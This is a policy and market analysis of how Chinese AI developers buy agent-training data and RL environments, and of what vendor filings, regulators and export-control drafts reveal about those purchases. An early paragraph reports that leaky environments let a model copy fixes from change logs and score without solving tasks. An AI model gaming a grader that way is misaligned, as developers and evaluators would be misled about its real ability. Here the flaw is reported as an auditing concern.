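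Experts are also available in China, where platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) a task to show an AI system how they would draft legal advice, assess a company's profits or assign work to a software agent, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). This pay is far below American market prices, although a vendor's price also includes software, checking and profit.

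Poor quality is the main thing holding Chinese buyers back. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that domestic vendors already supply leading Chinese developers with RL environments, many of them unreliable. As an example of what can go wrong, they say that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the code's change log, so a model could copy the repair from the log and earn the score without solving the problem. It's unclear whether Xiaomi or a vendor made those environments, and CMLKevin and Sun hope to run an auditing service, so they have a reason to stress the faults. But their account agrees with what Lambert heard about Chinese vendors in the spring.

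The effect of a ban would probably differ by subject. Developers could replace software-engineering environments fairly quickly, because Chinese engineers can write and check coding tasks as well as Americans can. These environments are the one product that ChinaTalk firmly traced to a Chinese buyer. American legal or financial work would be harder to replace because it requires people who know the rules and customs of those professions. A developer that badly wanted this material might buy it through a company in a third country, and the vendor would then have to work out who the real buyer was.

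The coding tasks matter more to an outside analyst, because buying thousands of long programming tasks would be among the strongest signs that a developer was training agents. A ban would shift these purchases to Chinese vendors or in-house teams. It could slow Chinese developers down, as Dagher intends, but it could also remove one of the few ways outsiders have managed to observe them.

Requiring vendors to report sales would serve analysts better. Vendors could keep selling, but would have to tell a government office the real buyer, the type of environment and the number of tasks. This is close to the customer checks in Dagher's plan, without the list of forbidden buyers. The office would still have to publish the reports or share them with analysts. Chinese developers who disliked the exposure could switch to domestic vendors, but they would give up better data, and a sudden drop in a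 developer's reported purchases would be worth investigating.

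## What do Chinese data companies reveal about their customers?

If Chinese developers moved their orders from American vendors to Chinese ones, outsiders would have to look for the sales in China. They would probably start with publicly traded vendors, because stock exchanges require them to publish figures that private firms can withhold. Speechocean (海天瑞声), a Shanghai-listed company founded in Beijing in 2005, claims to be the only specialist in AI training data on China's main stock markets.

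Speechocean (海天瑞声) reported revenue of 377 million yuan for 2025, 59 percent more than in 2024, in its annual report, *2025 年年度报告*, published in April 2026. That is $54 million at the company's year-end exchange rate of about 6.98 yuan to the dollar.

### What Speechocean sells

Speechocean sells most of its data in one of two ways. It collects or labels data to a client's order, and the client owns the result, so Speechocean can't sell it again. It also develops standard datasets at its own expense, keeps the rights and licenses them to as many customers as it can. It had 1,877 of these at the end of 2025, 1,313 of them for speech.

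A vendor has to advertise a standard dataset to sell it, but only the client and the vendor need to know about a custom order. Custom work is also growing faster. Speechocean's gross margin fell from 66 to 48 percent in 2025, mainly because custom orders made up more of its revenue and cost more to fulfil.

The company divides its revenue into four lines:

| Line | Revenue in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Gross margin | Speechocean's explanation for growth |
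|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 150.3 million yuan ($21.5 million) | −9% | 75% | – |
| Vision | 147.9 million yuan ($21.2 million) | +218% | 28% | Better vision models; a new delivery centre in South-East Asia |
| Text | 51.1 million yuan ($7.3 million) | +112% | 41% | Rewriting the text that accompanies videos; matching texts in different languages |
| Related services | 27.6 million yuan ($4.0 million) | +1,391% | 21% | Demand for AI applications |

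The services include building computer-generated presenters and a platform for synthetic voices. Nearly two-thirds of their cost went to outside technical work, such as developing algorithms, so this business has little to do with labeling.

### Where agent data could be

None of Speechocean's four business lines is specifically for agent data. A screenshot marked with the button a person clicked could count as vision, and a written task with a rubric could count as text. Both lines grew quickly, but Speechocean attributes the growth to video, images and translation, so agent data was probably a small part of either in 2025.

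Speechocean writes that demand has begun to grow for two kinds of data used to train AI agents. One is data on graphical user interfaces, the windows and buttons through which people operate software. The other is behaviour trajectories, which are complete sequences of mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and touches. Labelers also have to break a large instruction down into actions small enough for a model to learn. The company says marking up such recordings by hand is very expensive, so others in the industry are trying to extract the data automatically from screen videos that people have posted publicly.

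Speechocean plans to expand into both kinds of data in 2026 and says it can already provide agent developers with a complete service. In 2025, however, it spent 40 million yuan on ten research projects in other areas, including digital presenters, dialect recognition, self-driving cars and text cleaning. None was a tool for recording how people use software. The closest to agent work was a tourist guide that answers questions about the sights in Chinese and English.

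Speechocean's plans for 2026 also cover only part of what a developer needs. They include collections of problems in school subjects, university courses, science competitions and programming, with detailed solutions written by experts, but they do not mention building environments or graders. A developer could turn a programming problem into a training task by adding a test, so the programming collection may be the company's closest product to the coding tasks that DeepSeek made for itself.

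Speechocean's 2026 figures do not suggest a rush of new orders for agents. The company reported first-quarter revenue of 96.8 million yuan, up 39 percent. Zhitong Finance's *Haitian Ruisheng (688787.SH) announced semi-annual results* (2026) puts first-half revenue at 192 million yuan, which leaves about 95 million for the second quarter, only 10 percent more than a year earlier. Zhitong Finance attributes the growth to vision, speech and work for the labeling cities, and does not mention agents.

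That slowdown came just before Chinese developers took their lists of wanted data to American vendors in Seoul. Speechocean was apparently not getting many such orders, although some could appear in its accounts late. The company earned 38 percent of its 2025 revenue in the last quarter. 王 and 张 (2026) report in *2025 年报&2026 一季报点评*, a note for the broker Soochow Securities, that orders signed or agreed in the first quarter of 2026 had more than doubled. They list agents, AI video and programming among the reasons customers want more data, but give no figure for agent data. They also recommend buying the shares.

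### Named customers and numbered customers

Speechocean's annual report names Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and the speech-technology company iFlytek as customers, along with foreign buyers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung. In a comparison with its competitors, Speechocean adds Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and the American company Meta. Reporters and analysts have named six Chinese companies as customers of American vendors, and Speechocean lists all of them except Ant Group. It does not list DeepSeek either, but it does not present its lists as complete.

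The companies name customers without giving dates, products or amounts. Speechocean says it has served more than 1,200 customers in total, so that count could include a developer that licensed a single speech dataset ten years ago.

Speechocean's report lists the spending of its five largest customers but identifies them only as "Customer 1" to "Customer 5". Customer 1 spent 71.6 million yuan in 2025, or 19 percent of the company's revenue. The other four spent between 23.7 and 27.4 million yuan each. Four of the five, including Customer 1, were not among the top five in 2024.

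An analyst can get a little further by comparing these figures with others in the report:

- Customer 1 may well be American. Speechocean earned 19.12 percent of its revenue from the United States, which comes to 72.1 million yuan, and its subsidiary in Singapore had revenue of 72.3 million. Both are within 1 percent of what Customer 1 spent, as they would be if one American client bought through Singapore and accounted for nearly all the American sales. The match could also be a coincidence, since the American sales may have gone to several smaller clients.
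- China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is probably not among the five. It is one of Speechocean's named customers, and according to 海天瑞声's *2025 年半年度报告摘要* (2025), its investment arm held 7.95 percent of the shares in mid-2025. A holding above 5 percent would normally make it a related party, and Speechocean reports no sales to related parties among its top five customers.

If the guess about Customer 1 is right, the largest sum in the table did not come from a Chinese developer. The other four customers spent a total of 102.6 million yuan ($14.7 million). They could include Alibaba and ByteDance, or a carmaker and a provincial government.

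Speechocean also withheld some information as a trade secret, reporting that it followed its internal approval procedure but not describing what it left out. None of this is unusual for a Chinese listed company. The Shanghai exchange gave Speechocean its highest grade for disclosure in 2024–25, so other companies on the exchange are unlikely to be much more open.

Speechocean also identifies its suppliers by number. It paid Supplier 1 about 55.9 million yuan, a quarter of its total purchases, and the top five suppliers received almost half. The company has only 262 employees, and payments to outside firms for collecting and labeling data made up 81 percent of its cost of sales. The workers may therefore be a subcontractor's employees who have never dealt with Speechocean's client, and many of them would not know whose project it was.

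The section on risks doesn't help identify customers. Speechocean warns investors that 79 percent of its revenue came from existing customers, that subcontractors may raise their prices, and that it may develop standard datasets nobody wants. It also warns that new trade barriers could stop American clients from sending it data to label. It doesn't warn that Chinese developers might buy from Surge or Mercor, and it compares itself with older companies that also work on speech, vision and text. Its managers don't seem to think they are in the same business as the new American vendors.

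### Orders from the labeling cities

Speechocean works for the state programme as well as for AI developers. It has formed joint companies with local governments in Chengdu, Changsha and Baoding, three of the original seven base cities. Its stakes are small. In Changsha, for example, it agreed to put in 5 million yuan for a fifth of the company. It has also agreed with Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to build datasets on the local dairy industry, grass seed and tourism. In Pengzhou, a part of Chengdu, it has finished a collection of tourism videos.

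In the first half of 2026 this work expanded into the NDA's trusted data spaces. Zhitong Finance describes an agreement to supply them to labeling cities as a breakthrough for Speechocean. At the end of 2025 the company had also received 14.5 million yuan in government subsidies that it had not yet counted as income, slightly more than its net profit for the year.

Speechocean's customers include both the cities and developers who want agent data, so it was well placed to connect them. However, it describes the cities' orders in terms of cows, grass and tourists, and treats agents as a separate opportunity. This is further evidence that developers did not go to the bases for agent-training data, though it covers only one vendor's share of the work.

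### Appen, Datatang and newer firms

Appen, an Australian labeling company founded in 1996, also sells in China. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* reports that Appen is increasingly working for Chinese developers as data companies, whose established customers sometimes cut spending, look for new revenue. The article's opening does not name any of these developers.

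Speechocean, a Chinese competitor of Appen, lists Appen's main customers as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, together with carmakers and governments. Speechocean compiled the list from websites and public filings, and it would have good reason to notice if Appen advertised its work for Alibaba or Tencent.

Appen's shares trade in Australia, so it must publish accounts. Australia uses the international accounting standard on business segments, under which a company reports its revenue from any country that provides a material share. It must also report the amount when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of revenue, but it need not name the customer. Analysts could therefore learn from a sharp rise in Appen's Chinese revenue that somebody in China was buying more data, but not necessarily whether the buyer was a chatbot developer or a carmaker.

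Datatang, a Beijing company founded in 2010, had 312 employees in mid-2025, more than Speechocean. It also has to report to investors because its shares trade on the New Third Board, a market for smaller Chinese companies with lighter rules than the Shanghai exchange. Speechocean lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, the security company Qihoo 360, Lenovo and iFlytek as customers, along with foreign companies such as Intel and Samsung.

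Biaobei (标贝科技), a speech specialist founded in 2016, is more obscure. It has about 100 customers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and Xiaomi. Speechocean, a direct competitor, could not find out how many people Biaobei employs, so a foreign analyst is unlikely to learn what Biaobei sells to ByteDance.

All three Chinese vendors list Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as customers, so even a complete record from one vendor would show only part of what each developer buys. A developer could also hide a large purchase more easily by splitting it among vendors so that each order looks ordinary.

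The least visible companies are the start-ups that might sell reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Kourabi and Patel think successful Chinese vendors would "drastically accelerate" the move towards RL at Chinese developers, provided they had enough computing power. But their short account of the investors trying to create such vendors gives no names or sums. Such a start-up could have one customer and a dozen engineers, as many American environment companies do, and would have no reason to announce either.

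Start-ups that need more funding do have a reason to talk about their customers, because investors will want to know that a leading developer has placed an order. Founders may then let this slip to reporters, as sellers did in America. The most useful announcement for an analyst would name the customer and describe the environment, but a founder can reassure investors in private and tell everyone else only that the company serves "leading model developers". Speechocean's news of a contract to collect data from real robots is similarly vague, and 王 and 张 identify the buyer only as a leading Chinese robotics company.

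### Developers that publish accounts

An analyst could also look at the companies that buy the data. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax are unusual among China's specialist AI developers because they sold shares in Hong Kong at the start of 2026. Hong Kong's rules normally require a listed company to state what share of its purchases came from its largest supplier and from its five largest combined, but they don't require it to name those suppliers in its annual report.

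Those rules are meant to warn investors when a company depends too much on a few suppliers. An AI developer depends most on whoever provides its computing, so a data vendor would probably be outside its top five suppliers, and the developer would report what it paid the vendor as part of a larger total for research.

An analyst could still uncover a sale by matching two companies' accounts. If a developer reported paying an unnamed data supplier 24.2 million yuan (about $3.5 million) in 2025, the analyst could guess from Speechocean's table that the developer was Customer 4. This would work only if the developer itemized purchases of that size and both companies recorded the sale in the same year and treated tax the same way.

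Tencent and Alibaba have published accounts for much longer, but the companies are so large that their data purchases are not visible in those accounts. Tencent spends tens of billions of yuan a year on research, so it would have no accounting reason to list separately even $83 million, the amount that the Forbes estimate implies for the average developer's American purchases.

### How little of the market is visible

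The sums in Speechocean's accounts are small compared with the reported American sales. Its total revenue from mainland China in 2025 was 219 million yuan ($31 million), including what it earned from governments and telecoms companies. That is less than AfterQuery alone reportedly earns from Chinese customers. Even if Customer 1 were a Chinese developer, its $10 million would be about an eighth of the $83 million average.

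Speechocean has only a small share of its home market, so its sales can't show whether Chinese developers buy most of their data from America. It cites an estimate by the research company iResearch that China's market for AI data services was worth 5.8 billion yuan in 2024 and would grow by almost 31 percent a year. That implies about 7.6 billion yuan in 2025, of which Speechocean's sales in China would be 3 percent. By the higher estimate from Accenture and others, they would be less than 2 percent. The rest of the market could include large sales of agent data that no stock exchange requires anyone to report.

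Price differences also distort the comparison. If Speechocean's entire 51 million yuan text line had consisted of agent tasks, it would have covered between 3,700 and 37,000 of them at American prices of $200 to $2,000 each. At the 100 to 500 yuan a task that Chinese platforms pay experts, it would have covered between 100,000 and 510,000, although a vendor would also charge for checking, software and profit. Analysts who convert the yuan figure into dollars and compare it with Mercor's revenue could therefore underestimate how much training data it represents.

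Private vendors have little reason to name their customers. They have no public shareholders to inform, and a developer that places a custom order usually wants to keep it from competitors. Naming a client could also help rival vendors win it away. Large groups such as ByteDance and Tencent have even less reason to publish anything about their own labeling teams. ByteDance is private, so its labelers' wages are an internal cost, and Tencent's accounts combine its labelers' wages with those of many other employees.

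Measured against the four facts an analyst needs, the public sources come out as follows:

| Source | Did a sale happen? | Who bought? | What? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechocean's list of customers | Yes, but undated | Named | No | No |
| Speechocean's top five customers | Yes, in 2025 | Numbered | No | In yuan |
| Speechocean's revenue lines | Yes, in 2025 | No | Only speech, vision, text or services | In yuan |
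| 王 and 张 on Speechocean | Yes, over many years | Four named | No | No |
| Speechocean's lists for Datatang and Biaobei | Yes, but undated | Named | No | No |
| The Information on Appen | Yes | Only "Chinese model builders" | No | No |
| A developer's accounts in Hong Kong, at the minimum the rules allow | Not for data specifically | The developer | No | As a share of all purchases |

None of these sources connects a named Chinese developer with a product or an amount. The leaked data on Mercor was more useful because it connected Alibaba with software-engineering environments.

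The accounts are also published long after the sales they cover. Speechocean's sales for January 2025 were first included in an annual figure in April 2026, 15 months later. The company reports revenue every three months but breaks it down by customer only in the annual report, so an analyst watching for a sudden large buyer would have to wait for that report. By then a developer could have trained a model on the data and released it.

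## What does the Chinese state see, and what may foreigners learn?

Chinese officials can learn far more about the data trade than investors or foreign analysts can. The tax office had Speechocean's sales figures long before investors did, because Chinese companies normally invoice each other through a state system. But the rules written specially for AI cover less of the trade than one might expect.

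### What developers must tell regulators

The main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a company that offers such a service to explain its labeling rules, its algorithms, and the sources, scale and types of its training data. The inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

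The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train an agent on 50,000 office tasks and use it inside the company for a year without falling under Article 19.

Before release, developers must also file with the CAC any service that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes the large chatbots. The developer assesses its own service and submits the results with its labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass, of which there were 302 by the end of 2024. The public list identifies each service's developer but includes no information about the data.

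A technical guide for these assessments, TC260-003, came out in February 2024 and has since been replaced by a national standard. Under the guide, developers were to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and make sure that at least 96 percent were acceptable. A developer that bought data needed a valid contract and was to reject the data if the seller could not vouch for its source, quality and safety. Of all the AI rules, this one deals most directly with private purchases. An assessor could ask for the contract, but the guide did not require developers to publish it or submit a list of their vendors.

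The checks mainly cover content, above all political content. A test for a calendar program or a rubric on an oil-tanker company's liability would pass easily, and an official who read the file would learn little about how well the agent worked.

Labeling companies have their own standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates its April 2024 draft. The government issued the final version a year later, but CSET had not seen a public copy of the full text when it published the translation, so the final wording may differ.

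The draft requires labeling companies to log who opens or changes the data, in enough detail to trace how workers processed it, and to keep records of training, reviews and disputes. They must divide the work among labelers, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks, and nobody may hold two of these roles on the same task. At least 30 percent of the labeling for fine-tuning must concern safety. CSET notes that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

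An investigator who could demand these logs would learn how many tasks people worked on, and when. But the company keeps the logs itself, and the standard is only recommended, as its official number, GB/T 45674, indicates. The standard also fits agent-training data poorly. The draft defines labeling as attaching tags, categories or other information to samples, based on a model's responses to prompts. Under that definition, an expert who scores an agent's legal memo might count as a labeler, but an engineer who clones a spreadsheet program and writes an automatic test would not.

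The December 2024 Opinions call for "dynamic monitoring" of the labeling industry and early warning of security risks. Because they are guidance to officials, they don't oblige companies to report their customers.

### Invoices and payments

The state's best records of private purchases come from tax rules that aren't specific to AI. A value-added tax invoice, or *fapiao*, lists the date, seller, buyer, amount, tax category and a short description. If ByteDance paid a Chinese start-up 20 million yuan for simulated offices, the tax authority would know the date, the amount and both companies. It might not know what ByteDance had bought, because the seller could describe it as "technical services".

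Purchases abroad also leave a record. A company in China that pays a foreign supplier more than $50,000 for services generally has to report the payment to the tax office first. Most contracts of the kind Barber and Denain describe would exceed that amount. A developer could avoid reporting by paying from a subsidiary in Singapore.

The police and state security agencies can demand much more. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when these agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, once officials have completed an approval procedure.

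| Rule | Does it reach private purchases? | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures, Article 19 | The source of the data, if inspectors ask | No |
| Filing before release | The developer must have a contract | Only when the developer prepares a public release |
| Labeling-security standard | Work logs, which the labeling company keeps | Yes, if the company follows the standard |
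| December 2024 Opinions | No reporting duty | No reporting duty |
| Tax invoices and payment filings | Seller, buyer and amount | Purchases for them, but not the models |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | On demand | On demand |

The state could therefore find out almost anything about a developer's data, but it would need a reason to look. Tax officials see names and amounts but have no reason to learn what a grader is. CAC officials ask about training data mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. Nothing published suggests that anyone combines the two sets of records to estimate how much agent-training data a developer has.

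### What foreign researchers risk

A foreigner who asks the same questions has to consider several laws, of which the Counter-Espionage Law is the most serious. It used to cover mainly state secrets and intelligence. The revised version, in force since 1 July 2023, also covers "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. A list of the environments a developer has bought would normally be a trade secret, but if the developer also worked for the army, a prosecutor could argue that the list affected national security.

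In December 2023 state security officers in Hefei detained a South Korean engineer, a former Samsung employee who had worked for a Chinese memory-chip maker, on suspicion of passing on chip information. He appears to be the first South Korean arrested under the revised counter-espionage law. His case concerned what he knew as an employee, not an analyst's research, but a foreign analyst who wanted to confirm a data purchase would need a similar insider. The legislature has not since narrowed the law's definition of espionage, though the government has tried to reassure visitors and investors and now lets citizens of dozens of countries enter without a visa.

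In 2023 the authorities also acted against companies that research Chinese businesses for foreign clients. In March they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics bureau later imposed about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) in fines and confiscated income, because Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related" investigations without approval. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain.

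In May state television showed raids on Capvision, an expert network. Such firms arrange paid conversations between investors and industry insiders, and would be an obvious way to ask a former ByteDance engineer about data vendors. China released the Mintz employees in March 2025, but the approval rule remains.

Foreign users have also lost access to parts of some Chinese databases. CNKI, the largest collection of Chinese academic work, told overseas libraries that from 1 April 2023 it would suspend access to material including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Most of its journal articles stayed available. Wind, a financial-data company, restricted some foreign customers' access to data, including company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were reacting partly to American think-tank studies, including CSET's, that were based on open Chinese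 sources. Neither company seems to have announced a full reopening, so a foreign analyst may need a partner in China to look up who owns a small vendor.

Other rules limit what people in China may send abroad. The Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data" and sets stricter limits on "core data", the most sensitive category. The first known case after the law took effect in which officials classed such material as intelligence involved employees of a Shanghai company who had collected railway signal data for a foreign client. Investigators treated this as a crime, although it was an ordinary paid data job.

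The CAC relaxed the data-export rules in March 2024. Companies no longer have to treat data as "important" unless the authorities have notified them or announced publicly that it is, and much of the data exchanged in trade or academic cooperation needs no security assessment. However, a revised state-secrets law that took effect in May 2024 also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. An official who told a foreigner what a developer had put in its filing might break this rule as well as the confidentiality duty in Article 19.

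These laws have not stopped foreign research on training data. In spring 2026, Lambert and his companions asked leading developers about their environments and published the answers, and Chinese cities still post their subsidy forms online. The risk falls mainly on people inside China who could confirm a particular sale, which may be why ChinaTalk's source at a Chinese developer stayed anonymous.

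### From the July consultations to the October draft

In July 2026 Beijing was also considering limits on the models and their training data. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported the idea on 8 July. About two weeks later the Financial Times described talks between the Ministry of Commerce and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), the ministry asked about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and foreign downloads of model weights. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) is based on the same Financial Times report, so it is not independent confirmation. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* adds that the proposals included closer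 scrutiny of acquisitions.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The ministries allowed a month for comments.

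The draft would regulate training data indirectly, by banning exports of large models trained on core data and requiring a licence to export those trained on important data, even if the data never left China. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that the CAC defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

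There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can legally obtain from public sources. The other covers a model in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total, provided that it does not substantially improve core research in its field, the developer takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce it.

The 0.1 percent limit would leave plenty of room for agent-training data. If regulators count in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could use up to 30 billion tokens of important data. DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks, at an assumed 20,000 tokens each, would come to about 0.5 billion. The condition about core research would matter more, because developers buy agent-training data to improve what their models can do. To claim the exception, a developer would have to know where its data came from, so the rule might lead companies to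 keep records that a regulator could later request.

As the law firm describes it, the draft does not include the idea, raised in July, of restricting the training data itself. It does cover source code and technology for optimising training, so a dispute could arise over the software that runs an environment.

The plan to limit foreign downloads also became milder. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) or ranks among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had passed the computing limit as of 20 October, but four had passed the size limit. According to the Straits Times, the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on important data, whereas the law firm treats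 the training data as a separate ground for control. The law firm's reading seems more reliable because it goes through the conditions one by one.

The draft rules would not cover technology that is already public, and releases of open-source models would get automatic licences. Ministry officials describe these licences as approval more or less on filing in their answers to reporters, which IT之家 (2026) reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*. They also exempt foreign customers' use of a model through an API, an app or a website. Analysts who test Chinese agents by downloading or renting them would keep that access.

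The draft sets tests for agents based on task depth, accuracy, success rate and the ability to operate other systems. An exporter would have to measure its own agent against these criteria. Regulators might then have better evidence of Chinese agents' abilities than any foreign analyst, but only for technology that companies wanted to export.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring anyone who exports a technology on the draft list to register it first with the Ministry of Commerce. The rule also covers exports already under way. A company must register when it sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must state the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy, and that no earlier revision of the catalogue included such a register. In ChinaTalk's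 view, Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. The register covers technology leaving China, so it would not record a Chinese developer's purchases from Surge or Mercor.

### Beijing's reasons

The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the main reason for the revision. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the argument that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks. The ministry also presented the revision as routine, similar to what other major economies do, and not directed at any country.

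Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the change was "more than routine maintenance", noting that Beijing had chosen industries where China's lead is growing. The Financial Times reported in July that the ministry also had a commercial motive, to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and leading start-ups. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed because of a Chinese security review. Under the new rules, the government could block such a sale through export control alone.

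The safety argument explains the items on malicious code well, but it explains much less about the limits on chip and flash-memory design that Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also lists. The ministry probably cared at least as much about protecting Chinese companies' technology as about preventing attacks.

### Company secrets and state secrets

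Much of what outsiders can't learn about Chinese purchases would be secret in America, where vendors also withhold their customers' names and no authority records the sales. An analyst who finds no vendor named in a Chinese technical report therefore has no reason to suspect the government, since competition is enough to explain the omission.

Washington has also tried to control what leaves the country. The 10²⁶ threshold in the Chinese draft appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but not their purchases of data. Trump revoked that order when he took office. The threshold also appeared in an American export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

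California now requires more public disclosure about AI training data than Beijing does. Since January 2026 a state law, AB 2013, has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. The public therefore receives a rough version of what Chinese inspectors can ask for in private. The law also applies to Chinese developers that offer a service in California. But a general summary can satisfy the law, so these disclosures are unlikely to reveal that a particular vendor sold 5,000 tasks in March.

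The Chinese state adds to ordinary commercial secrecy mainly by making people afraid to talk. When Tong published vendors' internal documents, her sources risked their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit. A Chinese engineer who gave a foreigner similar documents could be charged with espionage if officials decided national security was involved. American law also punishes stealing trade secrets for a foreign government, but it doesn't treat a market researcher's unapproved survey as an offence, as China did with Mintz.

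State secrecy would matter most if the government wanted to hide an agent programme. It could classify the work, and leaking information about a supplier would then be a crime, whatever the supplier had sold. The American government could do the same with a military programme. For an ordinary commercial developer, the vendor's contract and the developer's fear of competitors probably keep more information secret than the law does.

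### What an arrangement between the two governments could ask for

The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss this. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes AI talks during trade consultations in September 2026. Days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the two sides announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a way to contact each other about AI safety.

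The dialogue's announced subjects do not include training data. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and alert each other to serious incidents.

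The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly hour amid disputes over chips and export controls. Afterwards, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

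At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He is therefore unlikely to accept inspections of American developers' data, and Beijing would probably reject inspections that covered only Chinese developers' data. A realistic request would ask for information that officials already have or could easily get.

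The exchange on testing is the easiest place to start. When the two sides compare how they test models, they could agree to include in each test report a short description of how the developer trained the model to act as an agent: the number of tasks, the kinds of software it practised on and the length of the longest tasks. For a public chatbot in China, the CAC could obtain this under Article 19. American officials would need the developers' cooperation or a new law, so the United States would be asking China for information that American officials do not collect themselves.

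The governments could also compare records of sales across the border. American vendors would report what they sold to Chinese developers, and China would report what its developers had declared as payments abroad. If, for example, the vendors reported $90 million in a year and the Chinese filings totaled $60 million, the two sides could investigate the missing $30 million, some of which might have gone through subsidiaries in Singapore. The American figures would also let Washington check Beijing's without relying on Chinese officials' honesty. But neither set of records would include tasks that a developer made itself or bought from a Chinese vendor.

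Beijing would have legal grounds to refuse details. Besides the confidentiality duty in Article 19, the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Combined totals for all developers would avoid most of these difficulties because they would not reveal any one company's orders. They would also be less useful, because a large purchase by one developer might not be noticeable.

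A request on behalf of researchers might be easier for both sides. China could state publicly that studying published records, or interviewing people about unclassified commercial work, is neither espionage nor an unapproved survey, and it could reopen the academic and company databases. Analysts could then check official figures against evidence the government had not supplied. The CAC set a partial precedent in March 2024 when it replaced a vague duty with a clearer one after foreign companies complained.

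Without such a check, information from Chinese regulators would help only against a developer that was breaking an agreement without the government's knowledge. If the government was running the covert programme, it would also be writing the reports.

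## Would an outside analyst notice a large purchase made inside China?

An analyst who doesn't trust official reports can still read what Chinese buyers, sellers and workers publish for their own reasons. Public bodies advertise for suppliers, cities list the datasets that local organisations want, and developers describe the staff they want to hire. Foreign researchers have used this material to study China's army, surveillance systems and AI companies. Nobody seems to have used it to look for purchases of agent-training data, so those studies are the best guide to whether it would reveal them.

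### What public buyers have to publish

China's Government Procurement Law applies to state bodies, and to public institutions such as universities and hospitals when they spend public money. Once they have chosen a supplier, they normally have two working days to announce the result. The notice should include the buyer, the supplier, the price, and the main goods or services with their quantities, so that losing bidders and auditors can spot favouritism. From a notice for simulated offices, an analyst would learn that a sale happened, who bought, what they bought and how much. State secrets and trade secrets are exempt from disclosure.

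State-owned companies have more freedom, since the law obliges them to hold tenders mainly for large construction projects and related goods and services, which would rarely include training data. Many still post other orders on their own purchasing websites to attract competing bids, but they can sometimes buy directly from one supplier. A private developer spends its own money and has no duty to make its contracts public.

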